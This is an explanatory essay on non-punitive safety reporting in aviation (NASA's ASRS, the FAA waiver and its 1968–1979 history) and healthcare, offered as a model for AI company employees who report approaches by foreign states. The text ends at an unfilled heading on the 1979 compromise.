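# Non-punitive safety reporting in aviation and healthcare as a model for AI staff approached by foreign states

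## Two kinds of report: a safety mistake and an approach by a foreign state

In non-punitive reporting, a regulator or employer asks people to report mistakes and hazards and promises to limit any action it takes against them. Aviation and healthcare both rely on it. NASA runs the best-known scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, funds it. In 2025 and 2026, US officials and AI companies warned of foreign approaches, which staff may also need to report. A foreign approach is an attempt by a foreign state, or someone acting for it, to recruit, pay, pressure or threaten a person for information or access. Like a pilot who has made a mistake, an engineer who has been approached may be the only person who knows and may suffer for reporting it.

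A nurse who picks up the wrong vial, notices before injecting and puts it back has had a close call, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The chart shows nothing, so only she can tell the hospital that two vials on its shelf look alike. If the hospital disciplines nurses for such slips, she has good reason to keep quiet, and the next nurse could make the same mistake.

A hospital gives up very little by promising not to punish a staff member for a mistake it would not have learned of without her report. Safety regulators call this a sole-source report. An authority gives up more when a witness, a radar recording or an injured patient would have revealed the event anyway, because it could then have imposed a penalty, and a careless person may escape one that he deserved. Schemes therefore exclude some kinds of conduct or event from protection, usually crimes and deliberate violations.

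### Five protections that people call "immunity"

Suppose a pilot climbs a few hundred feet above the altitude that air traffic control assigned, notices the error and descends. A reporting scheme can offer this pilot any of five protections.

- Confidentiality: the receiver knows who sent the report and promises not to reveal it. The pilot signs the report, and the office that takes it in keeps the name from the airline and the regulator. An anonymous report, by contrast, carries no name at all, so nobody can ring the pilot back with a question.
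- De-identification: the receiver removes every detail that could show who sent the report or who is named in it. The office deletes the name, the flight number, the date and the airport, and publishes only that a jet climbed through its assigned altitude.
- Use restriction: nobody may use the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against the people concerned. The regulator cannot build a case on the pilot's account, though it can build one on a radar recording that it obtained independently.
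- Waiver of sanction: the authority promises not to impose a penalty even though it may find and record a violation. The pilot keeps the licence and acquires an entry in a file.
- Transactional immunity: the reported event brings no penalty, wherever the evidence comes from. Under the ASRS before 1979 this covered everyone involved, so a controller who reported the climb would have protected the pilot too.

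An organisation can offer confidentiality, a waiver of penalties or de-identification without the others. With confidentiality alone, the regulator may still identify the pilot from a radar recording and suspend the licence. With a waiver alone, the pilot keeps flying, but the chief pilot and many colleagues know what happened. De-identification protects the published version but not the signed original, which a court might still demand if the receiver has kept it. Confidentiality without de-identification can also fail, because an office may withhold the name but publish a date, route and aircraft type from which any colleague could identify the pilot.

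It also matters who promises not to punish the reporter. A hospital can promise not to dismiss a nurse, but it cannot promise that the state will not prosecute her. Some schemes send reports to a third party that has no power to punish the reporter, as the FAA's does with NASA. The third party can credibly promise confidentiality because it has no case of its own to bring, but only the authority that can impose a penalty can waive it.

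### What an employee of an AI company might have to report

An odd message from a recruiter is the easiest thing to report, because an employee who forwards it to a security office has broken no rule. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a bulletin about Chinese intelligence officers who pose as recruiters or consultants. According to the Government of Canada's version, *Safeguarding our secrets*, the officers represent fake "cover companies" that look legitimate and claim to be based outside China. Their messages are hard to spot because genuine recruiters also write to AI engineers.

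The next stage is an offer of paid consulting, which starts to involve the employee's own interests. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* (2026), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes how two supposed consultancies wrote to the consortium's reporters after they had published an investigation of China's repression abroad. One sender, calling himself William Harrison of a Singapore firm, offered $300 an article plus bonuses without naming a topic. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes a similar offer to American semiconductor experts. A South Korean consulting firm offered them upwards of $300 an hour to work for unspecified clients,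 and the firm turned out to be a front for China's People's Liberation Army.

An employee may have wanted the money and taken a first call without asking the employer, whose contract may forbid outside work. Expert networks, firms that connect paid specialists with clients, make it even harder to know who is asking because they conceal the final client. The payment may not identify the client either. According to the Five Eyes bulletin published by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recruits often receive their money from the account of someone they never met while being recruited.

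The next step is a request for internal information, which seldom looks like one. Counterintelligence officers use the term elicitation for collecting specific information from an unwitting person through what seems like a friendly, casual conversation. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists some signs of it, such as a professional contact who asks for things outside the scope of a contract, a suggestion to move the exchange off official networks, or an acquaintance who knows a surprising amount about the person's work. In 2023 some expert networks sent employees of defence contractors lists of questions whose answers would have included export-controlled information. To report such a request, an employee has to explain how the conversation got that far, and perhaps what they said before they became suspicious.

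A threat to relatives abroad is even harder to report, because the relatives may be harmed if word of the report leaks. The Center describes a case from Boston, where a Chinese music student threatened a fellow student who had posted fliers supporting democracy in China. He said he would chop off her hands and alert China's security services so that they could target her family. A US court sentenced him to nine months in prison in April 2024. The victim was not an AI researcher, but the same kind of threat would work on anyone with family within a state's reach.

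A request is hardest to report when the employee has already met part of it. An engineer might answer three questions for a fee, the third about an unreleased training method, and realise a week later who the client probably is. To warn the company, the engineer would now have to confess. The Center tells researchers that people who help an unauthorised transfer, "wittingly or unwittingly", may face financial penalties or jail. Yet a security team would want this report most, because the foreign state now has a working channel into the company and only the engineer knows about it.

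This last case most resembles the pilot's altitude error, because the reporter has broken a rule and needs protection from the penalty. But the pilot slipped, whereas the engineer made a choice, perhaps a careless one, and may have committed a crime, which non-punitive reporting programs usually exclude from protection. A waiver of sanction does almost nothing for the employee who only received a message, since there is no violation to forgive. That person's risk is falling under suspicion and being quietly removed from a project, losing an access badge or missing a promotion. An employer can describe each of these as a precaution, so a promise not to punish would not prevent them.

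### Who could hurt the reporter

The employer is the first party a reporter might fear, since it can dismiss them, cut off their access and end the vesting of their company shares. It may also receive the report. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an account of Financial Times reporting, the AI company Anthropic has hired people with a background in American intelligence to monitor its own employees for "internal risk". An employee who tells such a team about a foreign state's approach may be telling the people whose job is to find insider threats.

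Prosecutors can bring charges of trade-secret theft, economic espionage or export-control violations. The risk of prosecution is a reason to stay silent, but also a reason to speak early. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had joined a Chinese talent programme. Association with such programmes is not in itself illegal, as the National Counterintelligence and Security Center notes, but a jury convicted him in December 2021 of lying to federal authorities about the affiliation and of failing to report income from it.

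Employees who are not citizens have to consider the immigration authorities. An engineer whose visa depends on the job can lose both, and may worry that a recorded contact with a foreign intelligence service will come up in an application for residence or citizenship, which the employer cannot rule out.

Finally, the foreign state itself can act against the reporter's relatives or property, or against the reporter on their next visit home. No American authority can waive its penalties. Only secrecy helps against this threat, so confidentiality and de-identification matter more to this reporter than any form of immunity.

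Staff with US security clearances must already report certain foreign contacts to a security office. An AI company employee without a clearance has no such duty and must weigh these four dangers alone.

### The evidence that states approach AI researchers

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that he had been in frequent WhatsApp contact through 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and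 repeatedly tried to recruit him for it. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* describes an alleged exchange from May 2026 in which the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", meaning that he agreed, and said when pressed that he would not leave until his stock vested.

If the messages are genuine, they show that someone close to a foreign government repeatedly tried to hire an engineer away from a leading AI company, but they do not show a request for secrets. Saudi Arabia invests openly in American AI firms, and a job offer is lawful. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, the complaint does not allege spying, and prosecutors left open whether the engineer wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government,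 or both. NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies* reports that his lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character". No court has yet decided the charge. He left custody on bond in late November, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. By 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke the $1 million bond, while his lawyer maintained that he was complying with its terms, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The order of events matters most for the question of reporting. The investigation began when colleagues found a device, and the alleged recruitment attempts became public only afterwards.

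The other documented cases come from related industries, not from AI companies. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. The semiconductor consultancy and the list of questions for defence contractors are real approaches described in official accounts, though the Center names neither the firms nor the people. This evidence makes it plausible that AI staff receive such approaches, but it does not show how many do.

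There are far more warnings about foreign states approaching AI staff than cases of it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote in August 2025 that China attempts to recruit American experts in AI and machine learning, and that foreign actors successfully poach them, but its examples come from chemistry, physics, aerospace and other fields. Lohn (2026) went further in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, saying that the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced AI researchers" to China. He gave programmes such as Thousand Talents as the temptation and Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people return from abroad, as the coercion. He named no researcher, and his source for the coercion is an FBI press conference about Fox Hunt.

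OpenAI's security briefings, which the Wall Street Journal described in October 2026, include a scenario in which a stranger befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and turns the talk from children to work. OpenAI also warns staff that someone may offer them money for trade secrets, according to a news-agency report in Rhein-Zeitung (2026), and Anthropic and Google have reportedly given similar warnings. These are training scenarios, so they show what security teams expect. When Anthropic registered to sell shares, it told investors that outsiders could pressure its employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such a document, but one sentence, which Constantin quotes, says that people using false identities have already sought jobs at Anthropic. That is infiltration from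 outside rather than an approach to someone already on the staff.

The strongest claim has the least evidence behind it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. His work at both companies gives his claim some weight, but the published accounts of the interview describe no specific case. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the statement irresponsible.

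Few cases are public. Approaches to AI staff may be rare, or they may be common but go unreported by staff and undisclosed by the companies that do hear of them. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without a count of reports, and no AI company has published one.

Engineers do nothing wrong by being approached by a foreign state's recruiter, whatever passports they hold. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that its concern is with China's government and intelligence services, and that Chinese people and Chinese Americans are often the victims. *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo in which researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States and Americans made up 37%. A security office that treated Chinese origin as a warning sign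 would cast suspicion on the largest group of top researchers in the country and give that group the strongest reason not to report approaches.

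## How a report to NASA's aviation system is handled, and what it does not protect

NASA, unlike the AI companies, publishes a monthly count of the reports it receives. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have sent reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA wanted such a scheme after an airliner crash in 1974 and asked NASA to run it. Wiles explains in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (2025), an article for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA expected few people to trust a scheme run by the agency that punishes them. The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), advisory circular AC 00-46F. The circular contains two separate promises to the person who reports and lists the events that neither covers.

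### From the pilot's form to the database

AVweb's 2016 article *ASRS* describes a typical altitude mistake. A pilot was flying to Essex County Airport in New Jersey at night, at his assigned altitude of 3,000 feet, when an air traffic controller told him to follow another aircraft. He was expecting permission to approach the airport by sight, mistook the instruction for that permission and began to descend. Then he noticed that the other aircraft was going somewhere else and told the controller, who directed him to his runway and didn't mention the descent.

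Suppose this pilot reports the mistake to NASA the same evening. He fills in a form online or on paper. The identification strip at the top has spaces for his name, address, telephone numbers and the type of event. Below it, he describes what happened in his own words. NASA's *Electronic Report Submission (ERS)* advises him not to save the report on a shared computer, such as one at work. If he files online, the website then gives him a verification code. NASA date-stamps his report on the next business day.

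Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data up to December 2023. ASRS analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA bars them from continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The two check whether the report describes a crime or an accident, because NASA must pass on such reports, and find that it describes neither.

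The analysts also look for urgent hazards. NASA's *Program Outputs* gives a defective navigation aid, a chart error and a confusing procedure as examples. If the New Jersey instruction looked likely to mislead other pilots, NASA could send an alert to the FAA after removing anything that could identify this pilot. NASA cannot order a repair, so an alert works only if the recipient acts on it. In 2023 NASA alerted Los Angeles airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would mistake the pavement for an active taxiway. After another alert that year, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and it promised a correction by October.

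An analyst may telephone the pilot, perhaps to ask what words the controller used. After the analysis, NASA mails the identification strip back to him as proof that he filed the report. He should expect to wait at least 14 days from the date he filed. According to the FAA's circular, NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The report is therefore confidential while NASA has the strip and practically anonymous afterwards.

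NASA also removes identifying details from the narrative. NASA (2021) calls this case-by-case work that needs operational expertise, because the analyst has to protect people without cutting what matters for safety. Here the analyst would remove the date and probably the airport's name, but keep the mention of darkness, the instruction to follow another aircraft and the pilot's misreading of it.

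If the controller has reported the same event, the analysts combine the two reports into one record. They code it under standard headings, check the coding and add the record to a searchable public database. They do this only for reports they select for fuller analysis, and NASA keeps just a broad category for the rest. It then destroys the originals, both paper and electronic.

The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The claim comes from the agency that pays for the system, and a colleague who recognised an event in the database might never tell either agency. But the claim is believable because, after a few weeks, NASA holds very little information that could identify a reporter.

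NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that it "does not verify or validate reports" and cannot confirm their details. Checking this pilot's account would probably mean asking the FAA for its radar data or recordings, and the request could help identify him. The database can show how a pilot came to misread an instruction, but it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because reporting is voluntary and analysts choose which reports to analyse in full.

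### The FAA may not use the report against the pilot

Two and a half months after the descent, the pilot in AVweb's article received an email from the manager of a local FAA office. The FAA was investigating whether he had gone below 3,000 feet and wanted him to complete a questionnaire.

The restriction on using reports would have done little for him at this point, even if he had reported the mistake to NASA. Under section 91.25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA's Administrator will not use reports to NASA, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, unless they concern accidents or criminal offences. The circular adds that the FAA will not ask NASA for a report and NASA will not hand one over. But when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller's account or an inspector's visit, the circular says that the Administrator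 "will take appropriate action".

The restriction matters most when the report is the FAA's only source of information about an event. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* mentions a pilot whose lightly loaded aircraft climbed faster than its pressurisation system could handle and exceeded one of its operating limits. It may well be that nobody on the ground noticed. If the FAA has no other source and cannot use the report, it has no case, and the pilot needs no further protection.

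### The FAA may find a violation but waive the penalty

The New Jersey pilot would have needed the waiver of sanction, which rules out a civil penalty or a suspension of his certificate, the pilot's licence, but not a finding of violation on his record. The FAA's reasoning is that filing a report shows "a constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations. The waiver has four conditions:

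1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action under the law on certificates (49 U.S.C. 44709) that discloses a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person broke aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

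The waiver does not mention revocation, the outright loss of a certificate.

Pilots and the FAA have disputed in court what "inadvertent" means. In July 1979 a Western Airlines crew landed a Boeing 737 at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. The FAA suspended the captain, Lowell Ferguson, for 60 days. He claimed the waiver because he had not meant to land at the wrong airport, which no one disputed. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld the suspension in *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982). Ferguson had chosen not to use the radio aids that would have identified the airport, had not studied the chart properly and had let his first officer land although company rules required him to do it himself. The court said that an inadvertent act does not result from "a purposeful choice". For example, a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude acts inadvertently if he misread his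 instruments, but not if he chose not to look at them.

The New Jersey pilot seems to qualify under this test because he misunderstood what the controller said. A strict official might object that he chose not to ask what the instruction meant. Almost any slip looks like a choice if someone goes back far enough to find a check the person could have made but didn't.

The Fifth Circuit's *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016) limited that argument. Richard Boeta had flown a small jet through airspace where controllers keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, instead of 2,000. Operators need the FAA's authorisation to fly there, and the company that held it for this jet had given it up four months earlier without telling Boeta. FAA inspectors met the jet when it landed. Boeta reported the flight to NASA within ten days, but the FAA suspended him for 60 days. The National Transportation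 Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, upheld the suspension because he "chose not to check" the authorisation. The court vacated the suspension, holding that he had no duty to review the document before every flight and that his failure to do so was therefore inadvertent.

Boeta's case also shows that the waiver applies even if the FAA knew about the violation before the pilot filed, and that the promise has some legal weight, although according to the circular its contents do not have the force of law. The use restriction has a stronger legal basis because it is a regulation, while the waiver exists in a policy document that the FAA has rewritten several times, most recently in 2021.

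Some pilots have wrongly believed that the five-year condition allowed them to send NASA only one report in five years. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, a trade-press article from 2007, carried NASA's correction that anyone may report as often as they like, including about events they only observed. The limit applies to the waiver, which a pilot cannot use again for five years after the FAA finds him in violation, even if the waiver spared him the penalty.

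The ten-day deadline encourages people to report before they know whether anyone has noticed. The New Jersey controller said nothing, and a pilot who waited for the FAA's email before reporting would have missed the deadline by about two months. AVweb's article also describes an instructor who landed without clearance after he and his student forgot to make a radio call, and who reported it "just in case".

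To claim the waiver, a pilot has to tell the FAA that he filed a report, because NASA would never disclose it. The usual proof is the identification strip. AOPA's 1999 *Legal Briefing* warned pilots that even an innocently worded description of the event on the strip could admit the violation. The FAA does not need to see the full account, so a pilot can be frank with NASA and brief on the strip. According to the same article, more than 90% of enforcement cases against pilots who had reported to NASA qualified for the waiver. That figure is old and comes from a pilots' association, so it is weak evidence of what happens now.

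The waiver covers only the person whose name is on the strip. NASA officials told AIN that some pilots had filed reports on behalf of themselves and the first officer, but these protected only the pilot who signed. AOPA therefore advises each crew member to file separately. The circular also excludes air traffic controllers who have their own reporting programme, so the waiver would not help the New Jersey controller if the FAA blamed him for an unclear instruction.

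The FAA may also choose not to punish a pilot who has no waiver. The FAA's *Compliance Program* describes the benefits of a "non-blaming, problem-solving, collaborative approach". In the New Jersey case, the FAA dropped the matter after the pilot and the FAA manager talked. An official can decide differently next time, but a pilot who meets the four conditions can hold the FAA to the waiver, as Boeta did.

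### Reports that NASA passes on with the name attached

NASA promptly sends any report with information about a criminal offence (its examples are hijacking, bomb threats and drug running) to the Justice Department and the FAA. It sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA. It does not de-identify either kind of report first, so the reporter's name is included. The use restriction and the waiver do not apply to accidents or crimes, and the report form has a warning in capital letters not to use it for them.

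Whether a reporter's name is passed on depends on what the report describes, not on whether the reporter did anything wrong. Under the circular's wording, if a mechanic told NASA that a colleague was smuggling drugs, the mechanic's own name would also go to the Justice Department. If he had not read the warning on the form, he could reasonably have expected confidentiality as a witness.

This exclusion does little harm in aviation, because most altitude errors and missed radio calls are not crimes. It would do much more harm in a scheme for reporting foreign approaches, where an office following NASA's rule might have to give prosecutors the name of an engineer who had answered a client's questions for a fee.

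### Employers and civil courts

Neither promise restrains an employer. Section 91.25 binds the FAA's Administrator, and the circular covers only what the FAA and NASA will do. An airline that learned of the New Jersey descent from its own flight data or from another crew member could discipline or dismiss the pilot despite his report to NASA. His one practical protection is that NASA will not tell the airline he reported.

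The circular allows organisations to send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, and some airlines run such reporting programmes. When NASA de-identifies these copies, it hides the pilot's identity from the public and the FAA, but not from the airline, which already has the original.

The rules do not mention civil lawsuits either. Someone suing the pilot or his airline could ask a court for the report, and neither document creates a legal privilege that would keep it out of evidence. NASA would have little to hand over after destroying the originals. But a pilot who kept a copy, as AVweb's article recommends, would have a document with both his name and his story, and a court could presumably order him to produce it.

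The closest ruling, made by a federal court in Kentucky in 2008, concerns airline-run programmes, not NASA's. The court found that no statute, regulation or common-law privilege protected airline safety reports in a lawsuit over a 2006 crash. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *United States of America v. Tinney* (2014) recounts that the plaintiff received the reports under a confidentiality order. A court might treat a pilot's copy of a NASA report the same way, but the Kentucky ruling does not settle that.

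### How many people report

The ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports in fifty years, and it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the April issue of its newsletter. It averaged about 400 a month in its first days. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, it received 65,656 reports, but by 2023 the total was back up to 106,087. In February 2026 it received 8,846, somewhat below the recent norm:

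| Who reported | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| General aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
| Military and other | 672 | 8% |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |

Since 1976 NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It issued 36 in February 2026, including 13 about airports and 8 about air traffic control equipment or procedures. Most reports describe nothing that needs an urgent warning, and several may describe the same hazard. Analysts also use reports that do not lead to alerts in their studies, and the newsletter says that ASRS reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule.

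The monthly total is an imperfect measure of how far people trust a third-party receiver. Some of the reports are copies of ones that employees first made to their airline's own programme, and the newsletter does not count these separately. Many pilots who write to NASA directly want the waiver, as AOPA's lawyer acknowledges. Their reports are still useful, because NASA learns about a confusing instruction whether the pilot wrote out of concern for others or to save his certificate.

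## What happened to aviation reporting when the immunity changed, 1968 to 1979

Pilots who report to NASA today get confidentiality, a ban on using their reports against them and a waiver of penalties all at once, so the monthly totals cannot show which of these persuades people to report. The years from 1968 to 1979 can show a little more, because the FAA introduced, withdrew and rearranged the protections several times, and each change is a rough test of its effect on reporting. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal article, gives the fullest account. It relies heavily on what pilots' groups, the controllers' union, NASA and the FAA told Congress in 1979, when they were arguing about whether to end the immunity. All of them had a stake in the answer, so their numbers need checking against one another.

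### The near-collision study of 1968 to 1971

In 1968 the FAA began a study of near collisions between aircraft. It asked people to report them and promised immunity. After about a year it revoked the immunity, and reports fell so steeply that the FAA abandoned the study in 1971. On its face this is the clearest evidence that immunity matters, because the protection changed while the subject of the reports and the agency receiving them stayed the same.

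But the evidence is second-hand. Eisenbraun took it from the 1979 hearings, where aviation groups were warning Congress not to let the FAA end immunity again, and he gives no counts. Finlayson and Ims studied aviation reporting for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and their *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (1983) describes a weak response throughout. They write that pilots were apathetic because they never had confidence in the promised immunity. If so, there was less reporting to lose when the immunity ended.

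Pilots also believed that the FAA had kept the study's data from them and had manipulated or left out some of it. The FAA drew a different lesson in 1975, writing that people's willingness to report had depended significantly on its ability to keep their names secret. Revoking immunity exposed future reporters to penalties and showed everyone that the FAA might go back on a promise, and either effect could have stopped the reports.

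### TWA flight 514 and the FAA's own programme of 1975

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew descended to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where they were allowed to fly that low, and the aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the National Transportation Safety Board blamed confusion over the controllers' terminology and a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly.

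The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had almost hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, on the same approach. The pilots had reported it to United's new safety programme, which accepted anonymous reports. United warned its other pilots and told the FAA, but nobody had a reliable way to tell other airlines' pilots, and the warning did not reach TWA. So the crash that led to the ASRS did not happen because a pilot was too afraid to report the hazard.

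The FAA announced its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. According to William Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA waived disciplinary action for people who reported promptly and for others involved in the event. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Reynard was a lawyer who ran the ASRS for NASA from 1980 until he died in 1996, so he was well informed but not neutral.

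Most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they remembered the near-collision study and did not trust the FAA to collect confessions from the people it policed. Few reports came in, and within months the FAA was negotiating with NASA to take the work over.

This is the most useful of the failures because the FAA offered immunity to everyone involved and people still did not report. The offer did little, coming from the agency that could punish them.

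### NASA takes over the reports in 1976

NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and the ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. In the meantime, the FAA asked the main organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners for their support. They agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after some small changes, including the removal of airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. NASA also set up an advisory subcommittee with seats for these groups. Reynard writes that the FAA offered the waiver of penalties although the groups had not specifically asked for it.

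If someone reported an event to NASA within five days, the waiver protected everyone involved, including people who did not know about the report. The FAA could check whether a report existed without learning who had sent it. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes a file that held only the date, time, place and type of each event. The FAA had 45 days from the event to ask whether the file contained a match, and NASA destroyed the entry on the 46th day. The FAA had to drop the case if there was a match or if it asked too late.

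The scheme did not cover accidents or crimes. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could still act on evidence from other sources.

Supporters argued that giving immunity to everyone involved made reports more candid, because a first officer could describe the captain's mistake without exposing the captain to a penalty. Under a narrower rule, the first officer might leave the captain out or not report the mistake at all.

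NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, and about 100 a week by the end of that period. By early 1979 it was receiving over 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000. Testimony to Congress put the increase over earlier reporting at about tenfold. That would mean the FAA had been receiving roughly 500 reports a year, but nobody gave the earlier count, so the tenfold figure is only a claim by people who wanted to keep the scheme unchanged.

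The jump does not confirm that immunity was critical, because the FAA's failed programme of 1975 had also waived penalties for everyone involved. Eisenbraun treats it as apparent confirmation, but the larger change was in who received the reports. More than 99% of the first reporters gave their names, which Billings and colleagues took as a sign that people did not fear exposure. Their reading is fair because NASA matched events to the FAA's questions without using names, though some reporters may have given theirs only to get a stamped receipt.

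Another change besides NASA's arrival was that the organisations that had opposed the FAA's programme now recommended the new one. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* calls the involvement of the whole aviation community, through the advisory committee, a major factor in the system's success, because committee members became advocates for it within their unions. A third-party receiver might have done much worse if pilots' unions had ignored it.

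### Langhorne Bond tries to end the immunity

On 16 March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would end what he called "blanket immunity". NASA would still keep reporters' names secret, and the FAA would still not use their reports. But if the FAA learned of a violation from another source, it could impose a penalty even if someone had reported the violation to NASA.

Bond argued that the immunity was damaging enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the immunity blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. Actions against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22% while traffic grew. Bond also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

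He did not think the FAA would lose much if reporting suffered. His regional directors had all told him that the ASRS had provided no significant data they did not already have. Much of what it did provide was unverified and nearly a year old. In six out of ten incidents involving human error, the report had come from an observer or a third party, who had no penalty to fear and would presumably keep reporting.

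His opponents included the pilots' associations, the controllers' union and John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA. Burton wrote that about 28% of the halted cases were stopped because the FAA had failed or been unable to ask NASA within 45 days, not because of a report. In another 40% he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures that may have helped cause the violations.

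ASRS managers had meanwhile examined a third of the questions that the FAA sent them in 1978. About 3,300 questions produced only 175 matches, just over 5%. In 21 of those matches, the FAA had dropped a case that the waiver did not cover, such as a deliberate violation, apparently because its staff did not know the rules. Critics added that only about 3% of the 5,500 reports a year concerned enforcement. That figure appears to be the 175 matches divided by the whole year's reports. If the 3,300 questions were only the third that the managers examined, the true share would be nearer 10%.

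Bond's numbers and his critics' numbers conflict less than they seem to. The FAA could ask NASA about any incident it was looking into, including many that would never have led to a penalty. Matches could therefore be a small share of its questions but a large share of the serious cases. If Burton's 28% applies to Bond's 116 cases, the FAA lost about 32 of them through its own delay and about 84 because somebody had reported the incident. Those 84 are still almost one in five of the cases it might have brought against airline pilots, so Bond was right that the immunity hurt enforcement.

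His claim that the FAA learned nothing new from the reports was weaker. In its first three months the ASRS sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards and received 108 replies, mostly from the FAA. Recipients had acted, were acting or planned to act on 70 of the alerts, and work was already under way on only 19 of those 70 when the alert arrived. NASA chose which reports to turn into alerts, so these were the best of the 1,464. Even so, the replies are hard to reconcile with the regional directors' unanimous opinion.

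Eisenbraun describes a case near Las Vegas in which a controller told a pilot on a dark night to descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion, then gave him a heading. The pilot had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of the problem, and after NASA passed it on, the FAA changed its procedures. The pilot had broken no rule and needed no immunity. Many others who reported confusing instructions or bad charts didn't need it either.

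The 116 blocked cases all concerned events that the FAA had discovered without the reporter's help. In return for the lost penalties, NASA got accounts of why experienced pilots had made mistakes, which radar recordings could not supply. The two sides were arguing about how many of those accounts NASA would have received without the waiver, but neither measured it.

Many of Bond's opponents also misunderstood the plan. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that nobody would give detailed information about an incident and then have the FAA build a case on it. Under Bond's plan, however, the FAA would still have been unable to use or even see a report. The misunderstanding persisted into the congressional hearings. Burton had foreseen this problem when he asked Bond whether an average pilot, already suspicious of the FAA, would grasp the distinction. People decide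 whether to report based on what they think they have been promised, and a legally accurate promise from an agency they distrust may not change what they think.

Each side accused the other of acting from self-interest, with some reason. Shortly before the announcement, a NASA study of ASRS reports had contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions, and a trade magazine called the timing suspicious. Bond also promised tougher enforcement in the same speech. The pilots' and controllers' groups were defending their members' protection from punishment. A lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association had recommended reporting as a way to remove the "punitive aspect" of an FAA overreaction.

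### The compromise of 1979

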